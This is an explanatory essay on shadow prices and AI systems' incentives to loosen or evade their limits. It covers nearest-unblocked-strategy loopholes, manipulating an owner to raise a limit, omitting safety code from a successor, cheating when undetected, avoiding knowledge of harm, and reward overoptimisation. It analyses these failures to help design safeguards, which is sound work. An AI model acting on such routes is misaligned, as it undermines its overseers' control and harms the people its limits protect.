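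Everitt and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Users' original opinions have value of control, but the algorithm cannot change them because they precede its recommendations. It can change users' later opinions, which also affect clicks, so it may have an incentive to manipulate them. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm instead for the clicks that a separate model of users' preferences predicts. The algorithm can still change users' opinions, but doing so no longer increases its reward. The robot's owner could similarly credit it with at most 21 dollars, the amount it can earn at a speed of 3, so that it would gain nothing from a higher limit.

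These diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, they do not help in comparing the strength of incentives. A multiplier measures how strongly the limit affects the objective, but it does not show whether the system's actions can change the limit.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A system can also get around a limit without loosening it, by finding an action the limit does not cover. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from putting on glasses that show it a picture it is built to seek. The agent might build a second agent to put the glasses on it, or build a screen that shows the same picture. Both would serve its objective without breaking the rule.

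Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the subject, illustrates it with an AI system whose objective is human happiness. At first the system tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that is not on any list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to advertising heroin. The programmers penalise each plan, and the system switches to a similar one that the penalties don't cover. Eventually the system is too capable for them to correct.

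Arbital's argument needs three preconditions:

- The system searches for actions that meet some criterion, so that when a rule blocks one action, the search may find a similar one that meets the same criterion.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden action.
- The system does not have a complete and correct account of what people value in that domain.

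In noughts and crosses, a ban on the central square works because the game has only nine squares, and anyone can check that none of the others is equivalent to the centre. A speed limit is similarly easy to check for a robot that chooses only its speed, but a robot that also plans its route might respond to a speed limit on the roads by cutting across a footpath. This shortcut can lower the limit's shadow price while the danger remains, because a looser limit would then help the robot less.

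Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, largely agreed but drew a different lesson. He thought people were unlikely ever to build systems that maximise X while an improvised penalty rules out certain bad solutions, because such designs look "totally doomed" for many reasons. He saw the nearest unblocked strategy problem as a reason to reject that whole class of designs, and thought reasonable researchers would be working on others, such as an agent that takes the actions its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky answered that they might really disagree about whether advanced agents will search for the maximum of anything in a rich domain. He bet that approval-seeking agents would do so too, once someone had worked out their design in detail.

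Developers have since built systems close to the form that Christiano dismissed, such as the one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Its penalty on harmfulness is less improvised than a list of forbidden drugs, because a model learns the harmfulness score from examples. But Arbital's argument also applies here, since human-labelled examples are unlikely to capture everything that people care about. Christiano may be right about which designs can work, but the problem is still relevant to the designs that people use.

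### Rules that have no price

Another response is to build a system that will not break the rule for any gain in its objective. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people's rights are rules of this kind, side-constraints that restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that such a constraint differs from the goal of minimizing violations. On Nozick's view, one may not kill an innocent person even to prevent someone else from killing three.

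The same entry uses the legal distinction between liability rules and property rules. A liability rule lets a person cross another's boundary without consent if they pay due compensation, while a property rule requires consent. A robot that pays 2 dollars per unit and drives at 4 treats its speed limit much like a boundary under a liability rule. Under a property rule, it would have to stay at 3 until the owner agreed to a change. It could still have a reason to obtain that agreement, by an honest request or by manipulation.

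Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, formalize rules without a price. Ordinary utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if option p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some lottery between p and r is exactly as good as q. Shakerinava and colleagues drop this assumption for one unsafe outcome and assume instead that any chance of that outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. The system then compares options lexically, which means it prefers the option with the higher probability of safety and considers the value of the task only if those probabilities are equal.

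No finite penalty can reproduce lexical priority, under which the system accepts no chance of an unsafe outcome in exchange for extra earnings. If an unsafe outcome costs M dollars, an action that earns 1 extra dollar is worth taking whenever its chance of causing that outcome is below about 1 in M. With a penalty of a million dollars, the system would take the action if that chance were one in two million.

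Giving a limit lexical priority makes a system's resistance to exceeding it infinite, but leaves the shadow price unchanged. A robot that would never exceed its limit still earns 3 dollars more when the limit is 4. If the priority rules out only driving too fast, the robot may still pay up to 3 dollars a trip to have the limit raised. In *Absolutist AI*, the philosopher Barrington (2023) argues for absolute constraints on AI systems but concedes that such a system "will be motivated to find loopholes" in its duties, so developers must specify the duties precisely and train the system properly to follow them.

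Some versions of the priority even favour a looser limit. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, the philosopher Douglas Portmore contrasts an outright restriction on certain acts with a high-priority goal of performing them oneself as rarely as possible. Suppose a robot has imperfect brakes that sometimes let it drift over the posted limit, and its overriding goal is to exceed that limit as rarely as possible. A higher limit would mean fewer violations, so the robot would give up any amount of earnings to have the limit raised.

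The priority removes the motive only if it also covers interference with the limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach to shutdown, giving an agent several safety objectives and using strict gaps in weight to rank them above the task. The paper proves that such an agent waits and preserves its shutdown switch in cases where a simple reward maximiser would not.

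### Risk brings the price back

A well-known problem with absolute rules is that they can forbid any action that carries some risk. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives shutdown instructions lexical priority over an AI system's task, but notes that a literal rule against killing might forbid the system to drive at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Similarly, an absolute rule against injuring people would stop a delivery robot from moving at all if its risk of injuring someone rose with its speed.

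In Barrington's solution, the system calculates the expected severity of an act's violations of duty and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of a number n that depends on the context. If two acts round to the same figure, the system chooses between them by ordinary expected value. Very small risks round to zero, so the system may drive to the supermarket. Because the system rounds expectations and not probabilities, a small chance of killing a billion people still counts for far more than the same chance of killing one.

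Rounding makes the rule usable but restores a limit with an ordinary multiplier. Suppose a trip at speed x has x chances in a million of injuring someone, and n is 6 in a million. Risks below half of n, or 3 in a million, round to zero, so the robot drives at a speed just under 3. At that speed, its earnings rise by about 4 dollars per unit of speed, as they do under the owner's limit. The robot would therefore earn more if n were larger or if its estimates of the risk were lower.

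An example from Barrington suggests another way around a limit. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If another chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do no harm. Suppose that a 1 percent risk of killing rounds to zero. Ronnie should then pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. Yet if he knew whether the first chamber was loaded, he should not pull the trigger in either case. Barrington defends this as a reasonable consequence of absolute duties. But it follows that Ronnie does better, by his own standards, if he does not look. An AI system with rounded duties could likewise have a reason to avoid finding out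 whether an action is harmful.

### Removing the conflict

Yudkowsky prefers to avoid building a system that has a reason to fight its limits. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that, by design, the human operators and an advanced AI system should never conflict. Developers should first ask how to make the system want its off switch to exist, and then how to guard the switch. Barriers are still worth having, just as a nuclear power station has a containment shell, but it is a bad plan to build a reactor expecting its core to melt down.

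Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep a system within bounds, and each bears on a different part of the argument from multipliers to motives. Opposition means stopping a system from doing what it otherwise would, for example by locking the rule-reading robot's file. The robot's objective still favours a higher limit, so only the lock prevents the robot from raising it. Limitation means the system does not think or act in areas where developers have not aligned it. A robot whose planner never considers actions that affect the file lacks the options that premise 4 requires. Direction means the system wants the right outcome, as the deferential robot does, so premise 3 fails.

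A system that is indifferent to its limit may still drop it. Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* points out that an AI system with no interest in a piece of safety code would tend to leave it out when rewriting its own software. The priced robot is indifferent to a limit of 3, so it has no reason to include that limit in a successor. The missing limit has no effect until demand rises and the successor speeds up to 4.

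But a positive attachment to the limit is hard to specify. *Non-adversarial principle* describes several attempts to make an AI system that fetches coffee accept a shutdown button. If the system only wants the button to exist, it also wants nobody to press it. If it wants people to press the button whenever they choose to, it wants them not to make that choice. If it wants to shut down once the button is pressed, it may first create another agent to fetch the coffee. The deferential robot's ranking must cover the same cases, since persuading the owner to edit the file can change the limit as effectively as editing it directly. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

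Developers could also reduce a system's motive to loosen its limit through satiation, which means giving the system things it wants that are easy for them to provide, as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. Suppose training has left a system with an unintended desire for high scores, which range from 0 to 1. Honest work on a hard task would earn 0.6. Cheating would earn 1 if undetected and 0 if detected, and it has a 0.9 probability of going undetected. Cheating therefore earns 0.9 on average, so the system cheats. If the developers guarantee a score of 0.95 for any work in which they find no sign of cheating or subversion, honest work becomes the better choice. The most the system could then gain by escaping every limit is 0.05 per task.

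The guarantee may also make the system less diligent, because little of its score now depends on the quality of its work. The method does not help with a desire that has no ceiling, such as a desire for ever more power. A system with both kinds of desire could even become more dangerous, because satisfying its desire for scores gives the desire for power more influence over its behavior. The system also has to believe the promise. If it thought the developers were only 90 percent likely to keep their word, and expected nothing otherwise, it would value honest work at 0.855 and would cheat.

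## When the local price misses the pressure

The argument from multipliers to motives starts from a positive multiplier, but in a problem that isn't concave, a system can gain a great deal from a looser limit even when its multiplier is zero. In a concave problem, a multiplier of zero does show that the system has no reason to loosen its limit.

### A contract out of reach

Suppose a customer offers the delivery robot an express contract that pays 100 dollars in total for any trip at speed 8, while a trip at any other speed x still earns 10x − x² dollars. Under a limit of 6, the robot drives at 5, earns 25 dollars and has one unit of slack. The multiplier is zero, and raising the limit to 6.1 would change nothing. But raising it to 8 would add 75 dollars a trip, and a robot that judged changes to its limit by earnings alone would pay up to 75 dollars a trip for that increase.

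With the contract, V(d) stays at 25 for limits from 5 up to just below 8, then jumps to 100. The multiplier is the slope of V at a single point, so it does not reflect the jump. Even at a limit of 7.99 the slope is zero, although raising the limit by another 0.01 would add 75 dollars. A positive multiplier can mislead in the same way. At a limit of 3 the multiplier is still 4. In a concave problem, that would cap the gain from raising the limit to 8 at 20 dollars, but the actual gain is 79 dollars.

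With the contract, measures of pressure that agreed in the original example also no longer agree. If the owner replaced the limit of 6 with a fine of p dollars per unit of excess, a trip at 8 would net 100 − 2p dollars. The robot would stay at 5 only if p were at least 37.5. If the owner relied on the multiplier of zero and set a small fine, the robot would drive at 8.

### The duality gap

The Lagrangian's fee, which also gives a credit for speeds below the limit, produces a third number. With a limit of 6 and a fee of λ dollars per unit, a trip at 8 is worth 100 − 2λ dollars, and a parked robot collects a credit of 6λ. The best choice switches from driving at 8 to parking when the fee rises past 12.5. At 12.5, both are worth 75 dollars, while driving at 5 is worth only 37.5, and no other fee makes the robot choose 5 either.

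Each fee still gives an upper bound on what the robot can earn within the limit. The lowest of these bounds is 75 dollars, but the robot can earn only 25. The difference of 50 dollars is the duality gap.

The local multiplier of zero is based only on a comparison of the robot's current speed with speeds close to it. For the same limit, the dual optimum of 12.5 depends on every speed, including 0 and 8, but it is not the rate at which V rises at a limit of 6.

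The dual optimum does give a valid cap on the gain from a looser limit, provided that the cap includes the gap. At a fee of 12.5, no speed makes the Lagrangian larger than 75, so the robot's earnings at speed x are at most 75 + 12.5(x − 6). Loosening the limit by u can therefore add at most 50 + 12.5u dollars to the original 25. For u = 2 the cap is 75 dollars, exactly the actual gain. The same steps give a general inequality, in which Δ is the duality gap and λ is the dual optimum:

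V(d + u) ≤ V(d) + Δ + λu.

In a concave problem with a multiplier, Δ is zero and the inequality reduces to the earlier one.

### Limits on an average

Now suppose the limit of 6 applies to the robot's average speed over many trips, and the robot may choose its speed at random. It can drive at 8 with probability 3/4 and park otherwise. Its average speed is 6 and its average earnings are 75 dollars, so it reaches the bound and the duality gap disappears. For any average limit d up to 8, the robot drives at 8 on a fraction d/8 of its trips and earns 12.5d dollars on average. The shadow price is now 12.5, equal to the dual optimum.

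Randomising replaces the graph of V with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. Here that curve is a straight line from zero earnings at a limit of 0 to 100 dollars at a limit of 8. The dual optimum for the per-trip limit is the slope of this line, so it is the true shadow price of a limit on the average, which is a different rule. If the danger comes from the speed of each trip, a limit on the average protects less, because it permits three dangerous trips in every four.

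Limits in reinforcement learning usually apply to averages. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit, with rewards and costs discounted by a factor γ at each step. Altman used linear programs to show that such problems have no duality gap under appropriate conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero whenever the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit. This is surprising because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, these problems are not concave in the policy.

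The proof describes a policy by what it does over a whole run:

1. Every policy has an occupancy measure, which records how much of its discounted time the agent spends in each situation taking each action.
2. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums over this measure, so both are linear in it.
3. Any average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some randomised policy. That policy gives each original policy a weight in each situation that depends on how much time the original spends there. If one policy spends nine times as long at a junction as another, the equal mixture follows the first policy there nine times in ten.
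4. Take the best policies for two different limits. Their equal mixture meets the limit halfway between the two, and its reward is the average of theirs. V at the halfway point is therefore at least the average of the two values. The same holds for unequal mixtures, so V is concave.

When the numbers of situations and actions are finite, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this to turn the problem into a linear program, which has zero duality gap by a standard result. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M limits has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With one limit, the agent needs to randomise between two actions in at most one situation.

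The theorem covers all randomised policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that the policy that produces an averaged occupancy measure may not be one the network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε, the best bound from the dual problem differs from the true optimum by at most ε/(1 − γ) times a factor that grows with the Lagrange multipliers. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the limits under the most pressure.

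They tested this in a simulated grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one. The limit required the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved each step exactly. When they forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful route.

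Paternain and colleagues also concede that many networks used in practice output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A robot with such a network could choose speeds scattered around 6, but it could not divide its trips between 0 and 8.

A zero gap also does not guarantee that an optimiser facing the right fee will stay within the limit. At a fee of 12.5, the robot does equally well by parking on every trip, driving at 8 on every trip or mixing the two. A slightly lower fee makes it drive at 8 every time, and a slightly higher one makes it park. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed a similar oscillation in a classifier with several fairness limits. Their training rule raised a limit's multiplier while the classifier exceeded that limit and lowered it while the classifier was below the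 limit. After accuracy had settled, the classifier exceeded each limit but one in 30 to 45 percent of iterations, and at least one limit in 85 percent.

The theoretical remedy is to keep the classifiers produced over many iterations and pick one at random for each decision. Elenter and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires storing a growing collection of models, and it makes decisions harder to explain. They proved that for a sufficiently flexible model, a classifier trained at the optimal multipliers comes close to satisfying the limits without randomising. But their proof assumes that the objective is strongly convex (the minimisation counterpart of curving strictly downward), which rules out ties like the robot's between 0 and 8.

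### Safeguards that overlap

A multiplier can also mislead when several limits restrict the same thing. Suppose there is no express contract, and a limit in the robot's file and a mechanical governor on its motor both stop it at 3. As with the rule that the owner posted twice, stationarity fixes only the sum of the two multipliers, which is 4 here. Raising one limit alone gains nothing, lowering one alone costs 4 dollars per unit, and raising both together gains 4 dollars per unit.

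In *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, Ho (2000) gives the general rule for linear problems, which he credits to a 1980 paper by Jacques Gauvin. The gain per unit from loosening a limit slightly is the smallest value its multiplier takes across all optimal sets of multipliers. The loss per unit from tightening it slightly is the largest such value. For the robot's file, these values are 0 and 4. In nonlinear problems, V can lack an ordinary slope even when every function is smooth. In *Lagrange Multipliers and Subderivatives of Optimal Value Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, Rockafellar (1982) uses multipliers to bound V's rates of change in each direction.

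Software can hide the problem by printing only one set of multipliers. Ho gives an example with four activities, three requirements and a minimum cost of 254. The first and third requirements both force the same activity up to the same level. The commercial program LINDO reported prices of zero for the first requirement and 13.5 for the third, while an experimental program reported 18 and zero. Raising the first requirement by 0.1 actually adds 1.8 to the cost, raising the third by 0.1 adds 1.35, and lowering either one alone saves nothing. A planner who relied on LINDO's zero would have expected raising the first requirement to add nothing to the cost. LINDO's output did contain a warning, because it listed the range over which each of the two prices was valid as zero.

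Safety engineers often overlap safeguards on purpose. The overlap helps because a robot that can tamper with only one of its two limits gains nothing by doing so. But if the governor breaks, the gain from loosening the file limit jumps from zero to 4 dollars per unit. And if the robot can change both limits at a cost of 1 dollar per unit each, it will raise both to 4, spending 2 dollars to earn 3 more. An owner who measured the gain from loosening each limit separately would get zero both times and could miss both risks.

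The same problem arises in factories and projects. Mukherjee and Chatterjee (2006), in *Unified Concept of Bottleneck*, describe a project in which task A takes two days and runs alongside tasks B and C, which take a day each, one after the other. The project takes two days, and shortening any single task does not make it shorter. The bottleneck is a combination of tasks, such as A and B. Safeguards therefore need prices for combinations as well as for single limits, although the number of prices grows quickly, from 7 for three safeguards to 1,023 for ten.

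Visible strain does not reliably show which limit matters. In another of Mukherjee and Chatterjee's examples, 12 customers an hour arrive at server A, who can handle 6 an hour and passes them on to server B, who can handle 4. Server A works at full capacity and has the faster-growing queue, but a faster server A would not increase the number of customers who leave, because only server B's capacity limits the output.

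### Choices that come in whole units

The express contract is an example of an indivisible choice, because the robot cannot earn part of the 100 dollars by driving slightly faster. Many practical decisions have this form, such as whether to build a plant or start a generator. O'Neill, Sotkiewicz and colleagues (2001), in *Equilibrium Prices in Markets With Nonconvexities*, discuss a case devised by the economist Herbert Scarf, in which a planner meets a fixed demand from two types of plant:

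| Type of plant | Capacity | Construction cost | Cost per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokestack | 16 | 53 | 3 |
| High-tech | 7 | 30 | 2 |

The cheapest way to produce 61 units is to build three smokestack plants and two high-tech ones, at a total cost of 388. The 61st unit adds 10 to the lowest possible cost, the 62nd adds 3 and the 63rd adds 5. At 63 units, the cheapest plan switches to nine high-tech plants and no smokestack ones. In a convex cost-minimisation problem, each extra unit would cost at least as much as the one before, and a single price could guide small changes in either direction. Here no single price describes what the next few units will cost.

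Indivisible choices also break the link between slack and price. If a warehouse has room for 3.4 units but goods come only in whole units, it holds 3 and has slack of 0.4. The limit still matters because it rules out a fourth. In 1960, Ralph Gomory and William Baumol tried to construct prices for such problems by adding artificial limits until the linear solution came out in whole numbers. But as O'Neill and colleagues explain, the resulting prices depend on which limits the analyst adds.

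Kim and Cho (1988), in *A shadow price in integer programming for management decision*, proposed a price based on averages instead of slopes. The average shadow price is the largest gain per unit over all possible loosenings, or the highest value (strictly, the supremum) of

(V(d + u) − V(d)) / u for u > 0.

For the robot at a limit of 6, the best loosening is 2 and the average shadow price is 75/2 = 37.5. This is also the lowest fine per unit that keeps the robot from exceeding the limit, because it cancels the gain from any excess. *Average shadow price in a Mixed Integer Linear Programming problem* (Crema, 1995) extended the idea to problems that combine whole-number and continuous choices. If the limit can change only in whole units, Mukherjee and Chatterjee consider only whole values of u. They also define the gain from a single extra unit, which is zero for the robot at 6. If returns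 diminish, this gain equals the average shadow price.

An average shadow price can overstate the possible gain when the limit is close to a jump. At a limit of 7.99, the price is 7,500 dollars per unit, but the robot can still gain only 75 dollars, from a loosening of 0.01. The average price should therefore be reported with both the size of the loosening and the total gain.

Another approach is to treat the choices as if they were divisible. *CvxCluster* (2026), a method for assigning computing tasks to servers, first solves a version of the problem in which a server can run part of a task. It keeps only the prices for processors and memory from that solution and uses them to place whole tasks. Like the robot's 12.5, these prices come from a problem that allows mixtures. They are probably a better guide when each task is a small part of the total than when everything depends on one large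 choice.

### Several limits instead of one slope

All these failures have the same basic remedy, which is to compute V at several limits instead of relying on its slope at one. With the express contract, the values are:

| Limit d | Best earnings, limit on every trip | Best average earnings, limit on average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $21 | $37.50 |
| 5 | $25 | $62.50 |
| 6 | $25 | $75 |
| 7 | $25 | $87.50 |
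| 8 | $100 | $100 |
| 9 | $100 | $100 |

When V can jump, the most useful first step is to compute the best value with no limit. If it equals V(d), no loosening can help. If it is higher, the difference is the most that any loosening could gain. V never falls as the limit loosens, so repeatedly halving the range of limits can then locate the increase. For the robot, V is 25 at a limit of 6 and 100 at 10. Trying 8 gives 100 and trying 7 gives 25, so the jump lies above 7 and no higher than 8, and a sweep that stopped at 7 would have missed it.

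When safeguards overlap, the owner should loosen the limits together as well as separately, and should recompute every price after removing or losing a safeguard. Ho's method for linear programs is to change each limit slightly in both directions and solve again, which gives separate rates of gain and loss. For whole-number problems, the changes must be large enough to reach the next available option, such as the fourth unit in the warehouse.

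Finding V at every limit takes a lot of computation. *A Unified Framework for Multistage and Multilevel Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) notes that constructing the full function is challenging even for linear problems, though approximations near the current limit can be useful. For a trained agent, each limit may require a separate training run, and each result reflects only what that run found. If training at a limit of 8 never found the express contract, the estimate of V would stay at 25 and the limit would wrongly appear to be under no pressure.

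## When the priced gain is not a real gain

Every price so far has been measured in the robot's own objective, earnings of 10x − x² dollars a trip. Suppose this formula leaves out the damage a fast robot does by wearing down the site's floors and sometimes hitting people, which costs the owner another 6x dollars a trip on average. The owner's real benefit is then 4x − x², which peaks at a speed of 2. At the limit of 3, going slightly faster still earns about 4 dollars more per unit of speed by the robot's formula, but the owner loses about 2 dollars per unit, so the robot has an incentive to exceed the limit even though doing so would cause harm.

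Researchers call an objective that stands in for what people really want a proxy. The proxy price of a limit is its ordinary shadow price. The real price is the rate at which the real benefit changes when the limit loosens and the system readjusts to suit the proxy. If g is the real benefit and x*(d) is the system's choice under limit d, the real price for a single variable is

g′(x*) · dx*/dd.

With several variables, the real price, unlike the proxy price, depends on how the system changes its choice when the limit is loosened. If a robot also planned its routes, it might use a looser speed limit to go faster on an empty road or in a crowded corridor, and the owner's loss would differ even if the extra earnings were the same.

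### Four combinations of sign

Orders to drive at exactly d show all four combinations because their proxy price can be negative, unlike that of a speed ceiling. In the last row, the robot carries urgent medicines and the owner's real benefit is 14x − x² instead.

| Ordered speed | Real benefit | Proxy price | Real price | Advice to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x − x² | +8 | +2 | Raise it. |
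| 3 | 4x − x² | +4 | −2 | Lower it, against the pull of the robot's objective. |
| 6 | 4x − x² | −2 | −8 | Lower it. The robot's earnings rise too. |
| 6 | 14x − x² | −2 | +2 | Raise it. A ceiling would not help, because the robot would slow to 5. |

Under a ceiling of 6, the robot drives at 5 and both prices are zero, but with the original real benefit the owner loses 5 dollars on every trip. So a zero multiplier does not show that the limit is in the right place.

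A multiplier can be positive even when the limit is in the right place. The best ceiling for the owner is 2, where the real price is zero and the proxy price is 6. An owner who corrects the limit from 3 to 2 will see the multiplier rise from 4 to 6.

The robot's motive to loosen its limit depends only on the proxy. The rule-reading robot would pay up to 3 dollars a trip to have its limit raised from 3 to 4, although the change would cut the owner's real benefit from 3 dollars to zero.

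### Why incomplete objectives push systems onto limits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why a system with an incomplete objective tends to end up at a limit. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, scarce resources force trade-offs between them, and each attribute has a minimum. The system's objective counts only some of the attributes. If the system settles, every uncounted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted one.

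The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and a rule keeps every attribute at 1 or more. The system then picks 7 for revenue and engagement and 1 for the other two, for a total of 16. Lowering the minimum for diversity would raise the objective by about 0.14 per unit, which is the proxy price, but reduce the feed's total value by about 0.86. The proxy price is small because diversity takes up few resources at that level, and it doesn't measure how much people would miss diversity.

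Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, under conditions that amount to diminishing returns in every attribute, utility falls below any given level if the minimum of some uncounted attribute is low enough. They offered two remedies. The first is to have the system hold the uncounted attributes fixed. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective values the counted attributes correctly, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the uncounted ones. The second is for people to keep revising the objective as the world changes, provided the system does not move too fast for them or obstruct the revisions.

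A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often it applies to agents in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. They chose a true reward at random, built proxies at various distances from it, and optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

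"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains geometrically why optimising a proxy can eventually lower the true reward. Every reward is linear on the polytope of occupancy measures. An optimiser that starts inside the polytope moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches a face of the polytope, it must turn and follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

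In a linear example, the proxy is 2a + b and the true reward is 2a − b, where a cannot exceed 1 and b has a higher ceiling. Starting from zero, the optimiser raises a by 2 for every 1 it adds to b, and the true reward rises. Once a reaches 1, the optimiser can raise only b, and the true reward falls by 1 for each unit. When b reaches its ceiling, the limit on a has a shadow price of 2 under both rewards, while the limit on b has a shadow price of 1 under the proxy and −1 under the true reward. The owner should loosen the limit on a and tighten the limit on b, even though both multipliers are positive under the proxy.

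Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. If the angle between the two rewards is known to be at most θ, a step is certain not to lower the true reward only if the proxy's gain per unit of distance is at least sin θ times its steepest possible slope. In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the turn and 1 after it, so the rule stops the optimiser at the turn, just before the true reward begins to fall.

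The robot's owner can reason the same way. If the omitted costs are at most 6 dollars per unit of speed, loosening the limit is safe as long as the multiplier is above 6. A small multiplier still puts an upper bound on what the system could gain from a looser limit, but those gains are also the least likely to be real.

In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward. It also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a drop in every possible true reward within the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

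### A budget for how far training moves a language model

The best-studied case of a limit on a proxy comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to score highly on the reward model. The reward model is a proxy, and developers often limit how far this training may move the language model from its starting point.

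They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives response y with probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it with probability π(y), the divergence for one prompt is

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the starting model refuses a request 10 percent of the time and the trained model refuses it half the time, with no other change. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. It is zero only if the two models respond identically.

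A KL budget K caps the average divergence over prompts. Average reward is linear in the response probabilities and the divergence is convex, so the problem is concave. Because the starting model also uses none of the budget, a multiplier exists. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the best model under a penalty of λ per nat is also the best model under a cap equal to its own divergence. The multiplier is the proxy reward gained per extra nat.

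If the starting model's proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a budget of K nats allows a maximum gain in proxy score of σ√(2K), and the multiplier is σ/√(2K). With σ = 1, a budget of 2 nats allows a gain of 2 with a multiplier of 0.5, and a budget of 8 nats allows a gain of 4 with a multiplier of 0.25. The multiplier never reaches zero, so moving further from the starting model can always raise the proxy score.

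### Where the true price turns negative

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens to the true reward. This required far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and validate proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

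With d = √KL, the gold score R under reinforcement learning closely followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The true price of the KL budget is the derivative of R with respect to KL:

dR/dKL = (α − β − β log d) / (2d).

It is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1) and negative beyond that point. Training that continues past it is called reward overoptimisation.

This example uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5. It sets the proxy score to 1.5d because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d.

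| KL budget (nats) | Proxy score | Proxy price | Gold score | True price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 1.31 | +0.04 |
| 7.4 | 4.08 | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 0.19 | 1.23 | −0.02 |
| 25 | 7.50 | 0.15 | 0.98 | −0.03 |

The proxy price falls smoothly through the turning point at 7.4 nats, and nothing in that column marks it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Noise in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, each gain in proxy score would still bring a fixed share of true gain. With equal variances that share would be half, so the proxy price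 would have the right sign but be twice the true price. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and their true price turned negative later.

The curve has a different shape for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here R = d(α − βd), and the true price turns negative at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, and their multipliers are not comparable.

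At a given distance from the starting model, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Collecting fresh feedback during training looks more promising. If developers divide the distance into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each, and α and β stay the same, the turning point moves to k times the original d. With two stages, the budget in the example could grow from 7.4 to about 30 nats before the true price turned negative.

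### Limits on the reward itself

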